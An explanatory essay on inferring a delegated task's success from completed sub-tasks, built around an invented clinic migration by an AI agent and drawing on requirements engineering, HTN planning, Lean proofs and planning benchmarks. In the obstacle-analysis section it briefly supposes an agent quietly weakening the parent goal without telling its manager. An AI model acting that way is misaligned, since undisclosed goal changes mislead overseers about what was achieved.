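# When completed sub-tasks show that a delegated task succeeded

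## What is delegated, what is checked and what is inferred

Delegation means handing a task to another person or system, which then acts on one's behalf. Managers delegate to staff, companies to contractors, and both now delegate to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps without a person choosing each one. Whoever takes on a large task usually splits it into sub-tasks. The *overseer*, the person or system that delegated the task, often sees only the list of sub-tasks and which ones are marked complete, and must judge from that whether the whole task succeeded. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, and researchers in automated planning have studied that judgement for decades.

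According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), delegating a task involves splitting up the work, transferring authority and responsibility, and being clear about what the delegator intends. Problems start with intent, because a list of steps can leave it out and still look complete.

Take an invented case, which will serve throughout. A clinic is changing its booking software. The manager asks an AI agent to move the appointments to the new system, so that every patient with a coming appointment gets a correct reminder. The agent works through five steps:

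1. Export the appointments from the old system.
2. Convert the file to the new system's format.
3. Import the file.
4. Compare the number of records in the export with the number in the new system.
5. Switch reminders on.

By Friday evening the agent has truthfully checked off all five sub-tasks. But it ran the export on Thursday at noon, and the receptionists kept booking appointments in the old system until the clinic closed on Friday. Patients who booked during that time get no reminder. The record counts matched because the same patients were missing from both the export and the import.

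The *parent task* here is the move, and its purpose is the reminders. The five steps are its *sub-tasks*, and replacing the parent task with them is a *decomposition*. The manager is the overseer, and the agent is the *delegated agent*. The *success condition* is what must be true for the parent task to count as achieved, which here is that every patient with a coming appointment gets a correct reminder. The manager delegated that outcome, saw the five steps checked off, and inferred that the outcome had been achieved.

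The inference also depended on *background assumptions*, which are conditions that the plan needs but no sub-task brings about. Here they included that the phone numbers on file were right and that nobody would book in the old system after the export. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* divides such assumptions into domain properties, which hold however the system behaves (an appointment on 3 March stays on 3 March whichever computer stores it), and expectations, which some person or device outside the software has to fulfil. One expectation was that the receptionists would stop using the old system, but nobody had told them to. An overseer who spots an expectation can turn it into a sub-task. If the list had begun with "close the old booking screen", the late bookings would have gone into the new system or not been entered at all.

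Similar cases are common in office work. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions and builds a list of spending from the finance workbook. The list is consistent, but it omits the subscriptions that staff charged to individual cards, and nothing in it reveals the omission. In another of their illustrations, the agent cancels a cheap, barely used tool. The cancellation closes the budget gap but silently breaks an integration that a retained tool depends on, so completing the sub-task damages the parent task.

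### Sufficient and necessary sub-tasks

G stands for the statement that the parent task succeeded, s1 to s5 for the statements that the sub-tasks were truly completed, and D for the background assumptions. The sub-tasks are together *sufficient* if G is true in every possible case where s1 to s5 and D are all true. An individual sub-task is *necessary* if G cannot be true without its completion. The sub-tasks can be only sufficient, only necessary, both or neither, which gives four cases.

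| Are the sub-tasks sufficient? | Is the sub-task in question necessary? | All sub-tasks done, and D holds | The sub-task in question not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The parent task succeeded | The parent task failed |
| Yes | No | The parent task succeeded | Open: it may have succeeded another way |
| No | Yes | Open: success remains possible | The parent task failed |
| No | No | Open: success is at most likelier | Open: success is at most less likely |

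"Done" in the table means truly done, which an agent's own report does not guarantee.

A plan can consist entirely of necessary steps and still be missing one, so a sensible-looking plan does not always belong in the top row. Plans tend to list steps that everyone agrees are needed, which makes them seem complete. In the clinic, switching reminders on is necessary unless someone is going to phone the patients instead. Comparing the record counts informs the overseer, but it is not necessary, because the reminders go out without it.

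Whether the clinic's list is sufficient depends on what D includes. If D includes "nobody books in the old system after the export", the list may well be sufficient, and the problem was that D was false. If D leaves this assumption out, the list was insufficient from the start. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but the first is much more useful in practice, because a manager who has the assumption in writing can ask the front desk whether it is true.

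A partly completed list of subgoals is even harder to interpret. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents play the video game League of Legends in real time, tasks about developing a character had an average subgoal success rate of 55.5% and a task success rate of 23.5%. The scoring makes some gap likely, because a task fails if any required subgoal is unmet or mistimed, so it cannot succeed more often than its hardest subgoal. The size of the gap depends on which subgoals the agents completed. Across the benchmark, they passed 52 of 108 checks for reaching a character level and none of 45 checks for a personal kill. An overseer who saw only that about half the subgoals were met would not know that the unmet ones included everything the agents could not do.

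### Tasks that consist of their steps

For some parent tasks none of this arises. Suppose the same manager asks a technician to run the weekly inspection routine on the clinic's defibrillator: look at the battery, read the expiry date on the pads, start the self-test, sign the log. If those four steps are the routine, then whoever has done them has run it, and the overseer has nothing left to infer. (Whether the defibrillator would work on a patient is another matter, for which the routine is only evidence.)

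A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from tasks and keeps replacing the compound ones with sub-tasks until only directly executable actions remain. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that the planner searches for actions that accomplish the tasks it was given, rather than actions that lead to a goal state. In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau give this a formal semantics. A "method" in their system pairs a compound task with one permitted decomposition, and an agent accomplishes the task by accomplishing all the sub-tasks in the decomposition without breaking its constraints. Those constraints can fix the order of the steps, or require that some condition hold before, after or between them. Completing every sub-task is therefore not always enough. A technician who signs the log before starting the self-test may not have run the routine, even if both steps are eventually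 completed.

Erol and colleagues distinguish achieving a goal from accomplishing a task. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one but does not accomplish the task of building one. In their other example, a round trip to New York, the traveller starts and finishes in the same place, so a check of the final state alone would pass someone who never left home.

In the standard version of HTN planning, the overseer can conclude little about the world from a completed task. Bercher, Höller and colleagues point out in *More than a Name?* that compound tasks in this version are just names, with no stated effects. Other versions let the designer state effects for a compound task ("move the cup" has the effect that the cup is at its new place) and then restrict which decompositions may count as carrying it out. Of the restrictions that Bercher and colleagues survey, the weakest requires only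 that each stated effect appear among the effects of some step, so a later step may undo it. A stricter one requires that whenever the steps run from a suitable starting state, they end in a state where the stated effects hold. By that standard, the heading "Move the appointments" above the clinic's list is just a name. It would guarantee something about reminders only if someone had stated that effect and shown that the five steps achieve it.

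### Steps as means to a result

The clinic's steps are means, since the manager overseeing them would be delighted to get the result without anyone doing them. An inspector who requires the weekly defibrillator routine would not be pleased to see it skipped, even if the result came about anyway.

*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, distinguishes a declarative goal, which describes a state of the world, from a procedural goal, which is a set of procedures to execute. In its example, a hungry cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table with food on it. If someone moves the food in the meantime, the cat can complete both jumps and find an empty table, so the plan succeeds but the goal is not met. The cat can also meet its goal without finishing the plan. If the chair has been moved and the cat has to go by way of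 a shelf, it may find food there and rightly abandon the remaining steps. The paper therefore gives each goal a success condition and a failure condition that do not depend on the plan. If the plan finishes and neither condition is true, the agent keeps trying.

Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, apply the same separation to HTN planning. They classify HTN tasks as procedural goals and attach to each goal a "succeeded" condition, which the agent tests against the current state. One of their simulated missions shows why an agent needs to keep observing the world. A rescue boat picks up tsunami survivors, and waves can knock people overboard on the way back. At the base, the agent notices that it has delivered fewer people than it believed were on board, so it forms a new goal to go back and search for the missing people, which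 it would not have done if it had only checked that the rescue task was marked complete.

Ordinary requests often don't specify whether the overseer wants a procedure carried out or a result achieved. "Move the appointments to the new system" sounds like a procedure, and an agent given only those words could claim with some justification that it had finished. Adding "so that every patient gets a correct reminder" makes the task a result. The five check marks then support the conclusion that the task succeeded only if an argument connects them to that result.

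### Results, lasting conditions and matters of degree

The argument also has to fit the kind of goal. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes goals to achieve, goals to maintain (or, stated negatively, things to avoid) and "soft" goals that a system satisfies more or less. In his running example of an ambulance service, getting an ambulance to the scene within 14 minutes of a reported incident is a goal to achieve, and one check at the right moment shows whether it was met. In the clinic, "all coming appointments are in the new system at eight on Monday morning" is a goal of this kind.

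Some goals require maintaining a condition, such as keeping an ambulance mobilized until it reaches the scene. Completed steps are weaker evidence for these goals, because each check covers one moment and the condition must hold for a whole period. A single lapse proves failure, but success can't be confirmed until the period ends. The *LOLPlay* agents had particular trouble with such goals. On tasks that required them to keep up their health or mana (the resource that pays for abilities), or to survive, they averaged 27.0% subgoal success and completed none of the tasks. *LOLPlay* also points out that some subgoals involve preserving something, such as leaving an ability unlearned. An agent that does nothing passes that check, so a pass may not show that the agent did any work.

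The clinic's success condition combines both kinds. Each reminder is a result to reach once, but the clinic wants these results to continue for as long as it takes bookings. Nobody can know on Friday evening whether they will. The parent task has no end unless the manager chooses one, such as "every appointment in the four weeks after the switch".

"The reminders should be clear and not annoying" is a soft goal, which no list of steps can complete. Van Lamsweerde uses soft goals to choose between alternative designs, not to derive operations. An overseer who wants a yes or a no must first set a threshold, such as fewer than one patient in fifty phoning to ask what the message means, and people can reasonably disagree about that threshold. Some quality goals are not soft, though. Engineers class confidentiality as quality of service, but it is plainly a goal to avoid something, because sensitive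 information either got out or did not.

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting vague work into parts that can be verified. Under their "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a sub-task's output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator breaks it up until the pieces suit the available checks, such as automated tests. This should make each sub-task's check mark far more trustworthy, but it doesn't by itself make the check marks better evidence that the parent task succeeded. All five of the clinic's sub-tasks are easy to verify, and a delegator who splits work according to what can be checked may well drop the part that can't. Tomašev and colleagues also provide for monitoring the final outcome, and the delegator would have to discover such an omission there.

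### A tool that completes the parent task automatically

Some software already infers automatically that a task is complete from its completed sub-tasks. Marcus' *Hierarchical Task Decomposition* documents a tool that coordinates AI agents on software projects. The tool splits large tasks, typically those estimated to take four hours or more, and assigns the pieces to agents. It calculates the parent task's progress as the share of sub-tasks completed. Once every sub-task is marked "done", the tool marks the parent "done", sets its progress to 100% and triggers the tasks that depend on it.

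For the clinic, the formula would give 80% after the fourth step, when no patient would get a reminder because reminders are still off. It would give 100% after the fifth. The automatic trigger is more worrying, because if the next task in the queue is "delete the old system", running it would destroy the only record of the late bookings.

Marcus does end every decomposition with an integration sub-task, in which an agent runs end-to-end tests and confirms that the components work together. A list of sub-tasks that includes a good test of the parent task comes much closer to being sufficient, though how close depends on what the test covers. In the clinic, a test that sends a trial reminder to one imported patient would pass, but a test that takes Monday's patients from the front desk's own diary and looks each of them up in the new system would correctly fail. The same doubt about coverage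 applies to the documentation's sample decomposition of "build user authentication system". It has a user model, login and registration endpoints and an integration test, but no password reset, which the same page mentions as an open question about such a task. The integration sub-task is also marked done in the same way as the others, based on an agent's report.

*ReCAP* (2025) is a framework for agents built on language models. When a task has no sub-tasks left, the framework prompts the model to determine whether the task is complete and to generate further sub-tasks if it is not, whereas Marcus immediately changes the parent task's status. However, the model checking the task is the one that did the work, and it would need information about the receptionists to answer correctly.

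## Checking that the sub-tasks are enough

An overseer can check whether a list of sub-tasks is sufficient before anyone starts work, because the overseer only has to work out what would follow if they were all completed. The clinic's manager could have asked on Wednesday what would happen to a patient who booked after the export but before the switch to the new reminders.

### Completeness, consistency and minimality

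Van Lamsweerde sets three conditions for a correct decomposition. Below, ⊨ means "entails" (the right side is true whenever everything on the left is true) and ⊭ means "does not entail".

- Completeness: {s1, ..., sn, D} ⊨ G. The sub-tasks and the background assumptions together guarantee the parent task.
- Consistency: {s1, ..., sn, D} ⊭ false. The sub-tasks and the assumptions do not contradict each other.
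- Minimality: for each si, {the other sub-tasks, D} ⊭ G. If one sub-task is dropped, the rest no longer guarantee the parent task.

Completeness is sufficiency under another name. It needs the consistency condition beside it because contradictory statements entail everything. Suppose the clinic's list required the receptionists to take bookings in the old system until Friday evening, and also required the old system's data to stay unchanged from Thursday noon. No course of events satisfies both requirements, so there is no possible case in which every sub-task is done and a patient goes without a reminder. The list passes the completeness test only because nobody could carry it out. (Sub-tasks that are possible together but undo each other's results are a separate problem.)

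A decomposition that is not minimal contains work that the parent task does not depend on. The clinic's comparison of the record counts is an example, though a manager would be unwise to remove a check for that reason. Minimality is also weaker than necessity, because a sub-task that cannot be removed from this list may have a substitute in another plan.

Van Lamsweerde's D is narrower than the one used here because he counts expectations as sub-goals. His approach is useful in practice because a sub-goal has an owner whom the overseer can ask about it, while an assumption at the bottom of a document often has no owner.

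### Milestones and time limits

Engineers can prove completeness with a theorem prover. Van Lamsweerde calls this heavyweight because it takes an expert and a failed proof gives little indication of what is missing. His lighter alternative is a catalogue of common decomposition patterns. Each pattern is proved correct once, and engineers then reuse it by filling in their own conditions.

The simplest pattern is the milestone pattern, in which we show that a condition C always leads to a target T by showing that C always leads to an intermediate condition M and that M always leads to T. In symbols, C ⇒ ◊M and M ⇒ ◊T together entail C ⇒ ◊T, where ◊ means "at some future time" and ⇒ means that whenever the left side holds, the right side does too.

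He applies the pattern twice to the ambulance service's 14-minute goal. The milestones are that the service has allocated an ambulance and that it has been mobilized. This gives three stages: report to allocation, allocation to mobilization, and mobilization to arrival.

In a constructed example, the service sets limits of 3, 3 and 9 minutes for these stages. A caller reports an incident at 10:00, the service allocates an ambulance at 10:03, the crew mobilizes at 10:06, and the ambulance arrives at 10:15. Every stage was on time, but the ambulance arrived a minute too late to meet the parent goal. With time limits, the milestone pattern guarantees arrival only within the sum of the limits, which here is 15 minutes. The decomposition would be complete if the last limit were cut to 8 minutes, or if it stayed at 9 minutes and the crew had to mobilize within 5 minutes of the report.

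The service might run for months before anyone noticed the faulty limits, because the three stages will rarely all use their full allowance on the same call. A good record on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence that the limits are sufficient.

The milestone also has to be the same condition at the end of one stage and at the start of the next. Van Lamsweerde mentions crews that mobilize a different ambulance from the one the system allocated. "An ambulance was allocated" and "an ambulance was mobilized" are then both true, but about different ambulances. The clinic's list (exported, converted, imported, reminders on) has the same fault. Its first step covers the appointments that existed at noon on Thursday, while the success condition covers those that exist when the reminders go out. The steps lead to the success condition only for appointments in both sets.

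Another pattern in the catalogue splits a goal by cases. Van Lamsweerde uses it to divide the mobilization of an allocated ambulance into two sub-goals, one for ambulances on the road and one for ambulances at the station. These sub-goals are enough only if every ambulance is always either on the road or at the station, so the pattern includes this as an explicit condition. If some ambulances wait at a hospital, and the service counts that as neither, the sub-goals don't cover them, and checking each sub-goal would not show the omission.

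### Looking for a way to fail

A list is incomplete exactly when s1 to sn and D could all be true while G is false. So the overseer can check a list by supposing that this has happened and looking for an explanation.

Software can search for counterexamples if someone has written the goals in a formal language. Van Lamsweerde describes giving the formula s1 ∧ ... ∧ sn ∧ D ∧ ¬G ("all the sub-tasks, the assumptions, and not the parent") to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way of making a formula true. The user first selects a few concrete objects and a maximum length for the sequence of events. Any solution is a sequence in which every sub-task succeeds and the parent fails, and it may suggest the missing sub-task. If the solver finds none, that rules out counterexamples only for those objects and for sequences up to that length.

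A manager can run the same search by hand. The manager imagines that it is Monday morning, the agent really completed all five steps, and one patient still got no reminder. The patient might have booked at the front desk at ten on Friday. Nothing the manager knows rules this out, since the front desk was open and using the old system. The manager can then add a sub-task, such as a second export after closing time, or write down the assumption that would rule out this case and check whether it is true.

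Each repair to the list of sub-tasks has to be checked as well. If the agent imports a second file on Friday evening, appointments that were already in the first file may now appear twice, and those patients may get two reminders. So the sub-task should be to import only the changes made since Thursday, and someone has to confirm that the old system can list those changes.

The search finds only the kinds of event that the searcher allows for. Someone who imagines the five steps as one uninterrupted sequence will never think of the late bookings, because that sequence leaves no time for anything to happen between steps. It helps to go through the gaps one at a time and imagine someone outside the plan acting in each, such as a receptionist booking an appointment, a patient rescheduling or a doctor cancelling a morning. Rescheduling is particularly hard to catch because the counts still match.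 If a patient moves her appointment from Tuesday to Wednesday after the export, the new system has the wrong day and sends her an incorrect reminder.

### Obstacle analysis

Obstacle analysis is a systematic form of this search. An obstacle to a goal G is a condition O that could occur and that, given the background assumptions D, rules out G. In symbols, {O, D} ⊨ ¬G and {O, D} ⊭ false. The analyst starts from the negation of the goal and keeps splitting it into possible causes until each is concrete enough to judge. In van Lamsweerde's example, a mobilized ambulance arrives late if it gets lost, gets stuck in traffic or breaks down. It gets lost if it is in an unfamiliar area and its GPS is not working.

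He recommends attaching these trees to the lowest-level goals, because it is easier to think of ways to break a specific goal than a general one. This works well when the expectations are among the listed goals. But the analyst can't attach a tree to an expectation that nobody has listed, so the clinic's tree has to start from the parent task.

The analyst finds the branches by asking what must be true for the target to hold, then negating each answer. For example, an incident is resolved only if an injured person who needs care receives it, and care requires that the ambulance carry the right resources, so an ambulance without them is an obstacle. The following table lists the obstacles found by asking the same questions about a correct reminder. Each can occur even when all five steps are done.

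| What a correct reminder needs | Obstacle | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment is in the new system | A receptionist books it in the old system after the export | Close the old booking screen before the export |
| The new system has the right time | A patient reschedules in the old system after the export | Import Friday's changes after closing time |
| The message reaches the patient | The patient has a new phone number | State the assumption, and have the front desk confirm numbers |
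| The reminder falls due after reminders are on | The new system sends reminders three days ahead, so those for Monday morning fell due on Friday morning | Phone Monday morning's patients |

The last obstacle is unrelated to late bookings, so a manager who had fixed only the clinic's known fault would have missed it.

Van Lamsweerde lists several tactics for dealing with an obstacle. Closing the booking screen is prevention. Importing Friday's changes is what he calls restoration, in which someone re-establishes the condition that the obstacle broke. Engineers also often weaken the goal, for example by promising reminders only for appointments made before Thursday noon. The clinic's list is then sufficient for a smaller result. The manager can legitimately choose this, but an agent that does so without telling the manager has changed the parent task.

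In *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model*, Ulfat-Bunyadi, Gol Mohammadi and Heisel object that KAOS, the method van Lamsweerde developed, offers only heuristics for finding assumptions, such as asking whether any other sub-goal is needed. They propose writing down, for each quantity that matters in the world, the quantity that the system actually observes. Wherever the two differ, the plan relies on an assumption that the observed quantity reflects the one that matters. Their example is a cruise control system that must determine which lane the car ahead is in. Its sensors cannot observe the lane, so the software estimates the car's relative position, and the design assumes that this position reflects the lane.

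At the clinic, what matters is the coming appointments, but the agent worked from a file. The file matched those appointments at noon on Thursday and was out of date as soon as the next booking was made. Of the methods described so far, this comparison would probably have required the least imagination to expose the problem.

In principle, a set of obstacles is complete, and the analyst can stop looking for more, when their absence guarantees the goal: {¬O1, ..., ¬On, D} ⊨ G. Van Lamsweerde describes a partly automated way to build such a set. A model checker, which explores the possible sequences of events, finds one in which the goal fails, and a learning program generalizes it into an obstacle. Once the user confirms the obstacle, the system assumes that it does not occur and searches again. For the goal of mobilizing an ambulance by phone, the obstacles found are, in order, an unresponsive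 crew, an ambulance that is not ready and a phone that does not work.

A set of obstacles can be complete only relative to the stated facts about the domain. If nobody has told the software that a phone needs a network, it cannot suggest network failure as an obstacle. For most delegated work, the practical choice is van Lamsweerde's other criterion, which is to stop when each remaining obstacle is either too unlikely to matter or has consequences the overseer can accept.

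### Circumstances that could occur and circumstances that did

Before the work starts, the list of sub-tasks has to be sufficient in every circumstance that the overseer considers realistic. After the work is finished, an auditor only needs to confirm that completing the sub-tasks guaranteed success in the circumstances that occurred.

Suppose a burst pipe had closed the clinic from Thursday noon until Monday, and nobody had booked or changed anything. The same five steps would then have been sufficient as far as late bookings are concerned, although the plan was no better. The auditor can check the old system's log instead of assuming that nobody booked in it after the export. Similarly, the ambulance service with the 15-minute total can check the actual times for a single call. If the three stages took 2, 2 and 8 minutes, the ambulance arrived on time, even if the stage limits were flawed.

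The auditor must establish those facts separately from the result. Otherwise the argument is circular, because any list of sub-tasks is sufficient if the circumstances include the parent task having succeeded. For example, if somebody else moved the appointments, watering the plants would count as a sufficient plan for moving them.

A favourable audit of one case also does not show that the same plan will work in another. If the clinic's second branch copies the five steps in a normal week, without a burst pipe, the steps may not be enough. An overseer who means to reuse a plan has to return to the more demanding standard and check whether the sub-tasks would be enough in circumstances that did not occur the first time.

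### Decompositions that software checks

In formal mathematics, software can check both that each sub-task is done correctly and that the sub-tasks together are enough. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows by its rules. For example, to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n, someone might split the work into two lemmas, or smaller theorems, one for even n and one for odd n. The main proof combines them with the fact that every whole number is even or odd. If someone forgets the odd case, Lean will reject an attempt to derive the theorem from the even case alone, even if the proof of that lemma is correct.

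Lean can check this step before anyone has proved the lemmas, because it accepts the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing. Several systems in which language models write proofs use this. The instructions in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) tell the model to use placeholders for the proofs of the lemmas, but to prove the main theorem from those lemmas without one. They also suggest ways to divide the work, such as proving A = D by proving A = B, B = C and C = D. This resembles the milestone pattern, except that Lean checks that the equations together prove A = D. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) likewise instructs its model to write sub-goals that entail the theorem.

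When Lean accepts such a sketch, the decomposition is complete in van Lamsweerde's sense, though every sub-task is still open. The lemmas may be false, and a model can easily derive the main theorem from a false lemma. This is another form of the consistency problem. The error shows up later, when attempts to prove the lemma fail. In *Hilbert* (2025), the model then receives the faulty sub-goal with a description of the problem, and rewrites that sub-goal and everything after it in the sketch.

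The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) splits a lemma that is merely difficult into smaller sub-goals, up to a fixed depth. Once all the sub-goals have passed verification, it inserts their proofs into the parent proof. The parent's status therefore depends on an assembled proof that Lean can check, whereas the Marcus tool changes a parent's status based on the statuses of its sub-tasks.

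An overseer still has to check that no placeholder remains. The workflow in *MechMath* (2026) replaces faulty parts of a proof with the placeholder "sorry", so the resulting file compiles with parts of the proof missing. Lean can report whether a theorem depends on such a gap, so this check is easy for anyone who knows to run it.

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to verify a sorting program and proves only that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that theorem, so the theorem needs to state that the output contains the same items as the input. At the clinic, someone could prove that every record in the export file reaches the new system, but the late bookings would still be missing because the theorem covers only the file. Facts about receptionists can enter a formal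 proof only as hypotheses, and Lean checks what follows from hypotheses without checking whether they are true.

### From an abstract plan to a detailed one

An overseer often approves a high-level plan and leaves the details to the agent. Researchers in automated planning have studied when the success of such an abstract plan carries over to the detailed plans that refine it.

*Abstraction in Planning* (Tenenberg, 1988) studies abstractions in which every problem with a detailed solution also has an abstract one, which planning researchers call the upward solution property. With this property, if no abstract plan works, no detailed plan will. The overseer usually needs to infer that a working abstract plan can be carried out in detail, which the property does not guarantee. For example, a travel plan that ignores prices may work in the abstract by putting the traveller on a flight to New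 York, even though the traveller cannot afford any of the tickets.

*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1994) defines the downward refinement property, which supports this inference. When the property holds, if a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution can be filled in to produce one. A planner then never has to go back and change the abstract plan. The travel example lacks the property if the traveller could afford the train, because a detailed solution exists but the abstract plan to fly cannot be filled in to produce one.

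*Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2007) applies the guarantee to individual plans. It describes a high-level action by the set of states an agent could reach by choosing how to carry it out. If the set for the whole abstract plan includes a state that satisfies the goal, at least one detailed version of the plan succeeds. Exact sets are often too complicated to compute, so the planner can use an underestimate of the set to prove that a plan can work and an overestimate to prove that it cannot.

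These guarantees ensure that at least one refinement succeeds. "Angelic" refers to the assumption that whoever fills in the details will choose well, which is reasonable when the planner chooses. An overseer who delegates leaves that choice to the agent. Exporting after closing time on Friday is a refinement of "export the appointments" that captures every booking, but the agent picked a different one. For the overseer, every refinement that the instructions permit should succeed. This is a much stronger requirement, and the easiest way to meet it is usually to permit fewer refinements, by writing "export the appointments after the clinic closes on Friday".

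### How complete model-written decompositions are

Language models now write many of these lists, and some systems also have a model judge whether a list is sufficient. In *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model scores three candidate decompositions for qualities that include coverage and sufficiency. The system starts with the best one and can revise it later. When Li and colleagues froze the initial decomposition, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 53.70% to 50.62% with gpt-4o-mini, a small and old model by 2026 standards. The drop suggests that the advance scoring passed some decompositions that could still be improved. It does not show how many of them lacked a step, because the system makes revisions in response to sub-tasks that fail to run or receive erratic scores.

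*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) tests sufficiency more directly. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, broke benchmark questions into steps and answered each step. A second model, Opus 4.6, then had to work out the final answer from those steps and answers, without being shown it or the original question. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps go from 16 eggs to 13 and then to 9, and multiplying by $2 gives $18. If the steps had left out the baking, the second model would have arrived at $26.

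Opus 4.6 recovered the right answer for 99.31% of the questions from Math-Hard, 99.09% of those from a set on arithmetic with dates and times, and 87.52% of those from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GSM8K was the easiest of the three for the models that An and colleagues later evaluated, yet about one in eight of its decompositions failed the test, so even an easy question can evidently have an incomplete list of sub-tasks.

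These percentages are probably somewhat generous. A strong model can supply a missing step itself, so an incomplete list can pass. An and colleagues also kept only the questions that the first model answered correctly at every level of assistance. On Math-Hard, 773 of about 1,320 questions remained, and these seem to have been easier. If the reconstruction test used the filtered sets, it left out many of the decompositions most likely to be faulty. And a mathematics question contains everything needed to answer it, so no list could fail because of something like the receptionists.

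Other researchers compare a model's list of sub-tasks with a reference list. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) does this for 104 tasks on live websites, with reference steps based on expert annotations. Plans that gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary language omitted 4.2% of the reference steps and only partly captured another 5.7%. When the model had to use a formal planning language that states each step's preconditions and effects, it omitted 2.2% and partly captured 7.4%.

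The omission rates look small partly because they are per step. The reference plans had 3.04 steps on average, so a 4.2% rate means about 0.13 missing steps per plan. If each missing step was in a different plan, about one plan in eight lacked a step. If partial matches are counted too, the figure could be three in ten. A partial match can be enough to spoil the result. For example, one reference step called for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but the model's plan filtered for cars made before 2015, which drops the lower limit and excludes 2015 itself.

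The matching has weaknesses. gpt-5-nano both wrote the plans and judged the matches, although Aghzal and colleagues checked a subset of its outputs by hand. A reference list also describes only one way to do the task. When the agents revised their formal plans after running into difficulty, the share of omitted reference steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, yet Aghzal and colleagues report that revising improved task success. The revised plans may have taken another route or left out steps already done.

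Wording causes even more trouble in a small audit in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026). They asked Qwen-2.5 14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, to plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a simulated world of rooms, keys and doors. Its plans covered 54.8% of the reference sub-goals on average. A reference sub-goal counted as covered if at least half of its significant words appeared in one of the model's sub-goals, in the right order within the plan. The model tended to write "Turn left to face the wall" where the reference list had something like "go to the key", so a plan could lead to the key and get no credit. The plans averaged 8 sub-goals against about 3.6 in the reference lists, and 5.3 of the 8 matched no reference sub-goal. With 20 tasks, one modest model and this scoring rule, the 54.8% figure is weak evidence of how often the plans would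 have failed.

*Only Ask What You Don't Know* (2026) tests a stronger planner on questions that a system answers by looking up several passages of text. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.5 as the planner raised the number of sub-questions that matched a needed passage from 3,561 to 4,525, about 27%, while redundant sub-questions fell only from 2,823 to 2,609. The stronger planner covered more of what was needed, but these counts do not show what share of the plans were complete. A higher count is also not always better. The paper's own method searches first and then plans only for what is still unknown, which lowers the number of necessary sub-questions to 1,673 because the search has already dealt with many of the others.

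Adding steps to a plan does not necessarily fill its gaps. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that solve programming tasks, which is related to a task plan but not identical. It found completeness problems in 44.5% of the tasks, mostly missed requirements and neglected conditions or edge cases. Extra steps did not reliably fix these problems unless they explicitly addressed the omitted requirements. If that holds for plans too, the clinic's manager would gain much more by asking the agent about the patient who books on Friday than by asking for a more detailed list.

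## Checking which sub-tasks are needed

If a list of sub-tasks is sufficient, the overseer knows what to conclude when every step is done. If the agent skipped a step or failed at it, the overseer has to know whether the parent task could have succeeded anyway. People usually settle this by asking whether the step was "necessary", but they can mean three different things by that word:

- This plan does not work without the step.
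- No plan works without the step. In symbols, G → s.
- The overseer requires the step for its own sake.

The original plan needs the conversion step in the clinic's list if the new system cannot read the old system's files, because the import would fail without it. If the supplier then releases an update that reads the old format, the agent can import the exported file directly, and converting it first would only risk garbling the dates. Van Lamsweerde's minimality condition tests only whether a sub-task is necessary to a particular plan, as conversion was to the original one.

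Some things are necessary under any plan. A patient cannot get a correct reminder unless the sender has the right appointment time. The sender may get that time from a file, a direct connection between the two databases, or a receptionist who types it in. Claims that something is necessary under any plan are usually safer when they describe a condition rather than an action, because several actions can bring about the same condition.

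A consent form is an example of the third meaning. A surgeon could remove an appendix just as well without the patient's signature, but the hospital would not accept the operation as properly done. Similarly, the clinic's manager might require patients' consent before their phone numbers go to a new supplier, although the reminders would arrive without it. The manager has then made consent part of the success condition, so no plan can succeed without it. The agent cannot work this out by studying how reminders are sent, so the manager has to state it. A manager who is unsure whether a step is of this kind can ask, "Would I accept the same result without this step?"

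### What a failed step shows

Engineers often draw a plan as a goal tree, with lines from each goal to its sub-goals. Winikoff (2019) explains in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties* that sub-goals joined by "and" in such a tree are together sufficient for the goal: (s1 ∧ ... ∧ sn) → G. So if the goal failed, at least one sub-goal failed, but a failed sub-goal doesn't imply that the goal failed.

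Winikoff needs that last inference because his method starts from a harm and works down to the specific ways it could happen. In his example, a robot looks after an elderly person at home. Its goal is to keep the person safe, and its two sub-goals are to monitor them and to accompany them when they go out. To conclude that the robot has failed to keep the person safe if it doesn't accompany them, he has to "strengthen" that part of the tree to G ↔ (s1 ∧ ... ∧ sn). He does this one goal at a time because each strengthening is an additional claim that the designer must be willing to defend.

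Winikoff counts exposing the person to danger as harm, even if she goes out alone and comes home unhurt. Most people would judge a small child crossing a busy road the same way. The safety sub-goal is therefore necessary largely because of how he defines the goal. His rule that the person will forget a task without a reminder can't be defended this way. He calls it overly strong and notes that a correct version would need probabilities. An overseer who took the rule literally would conclude from one missed reminder that the person had missed her medication, when she may well have remembered it.

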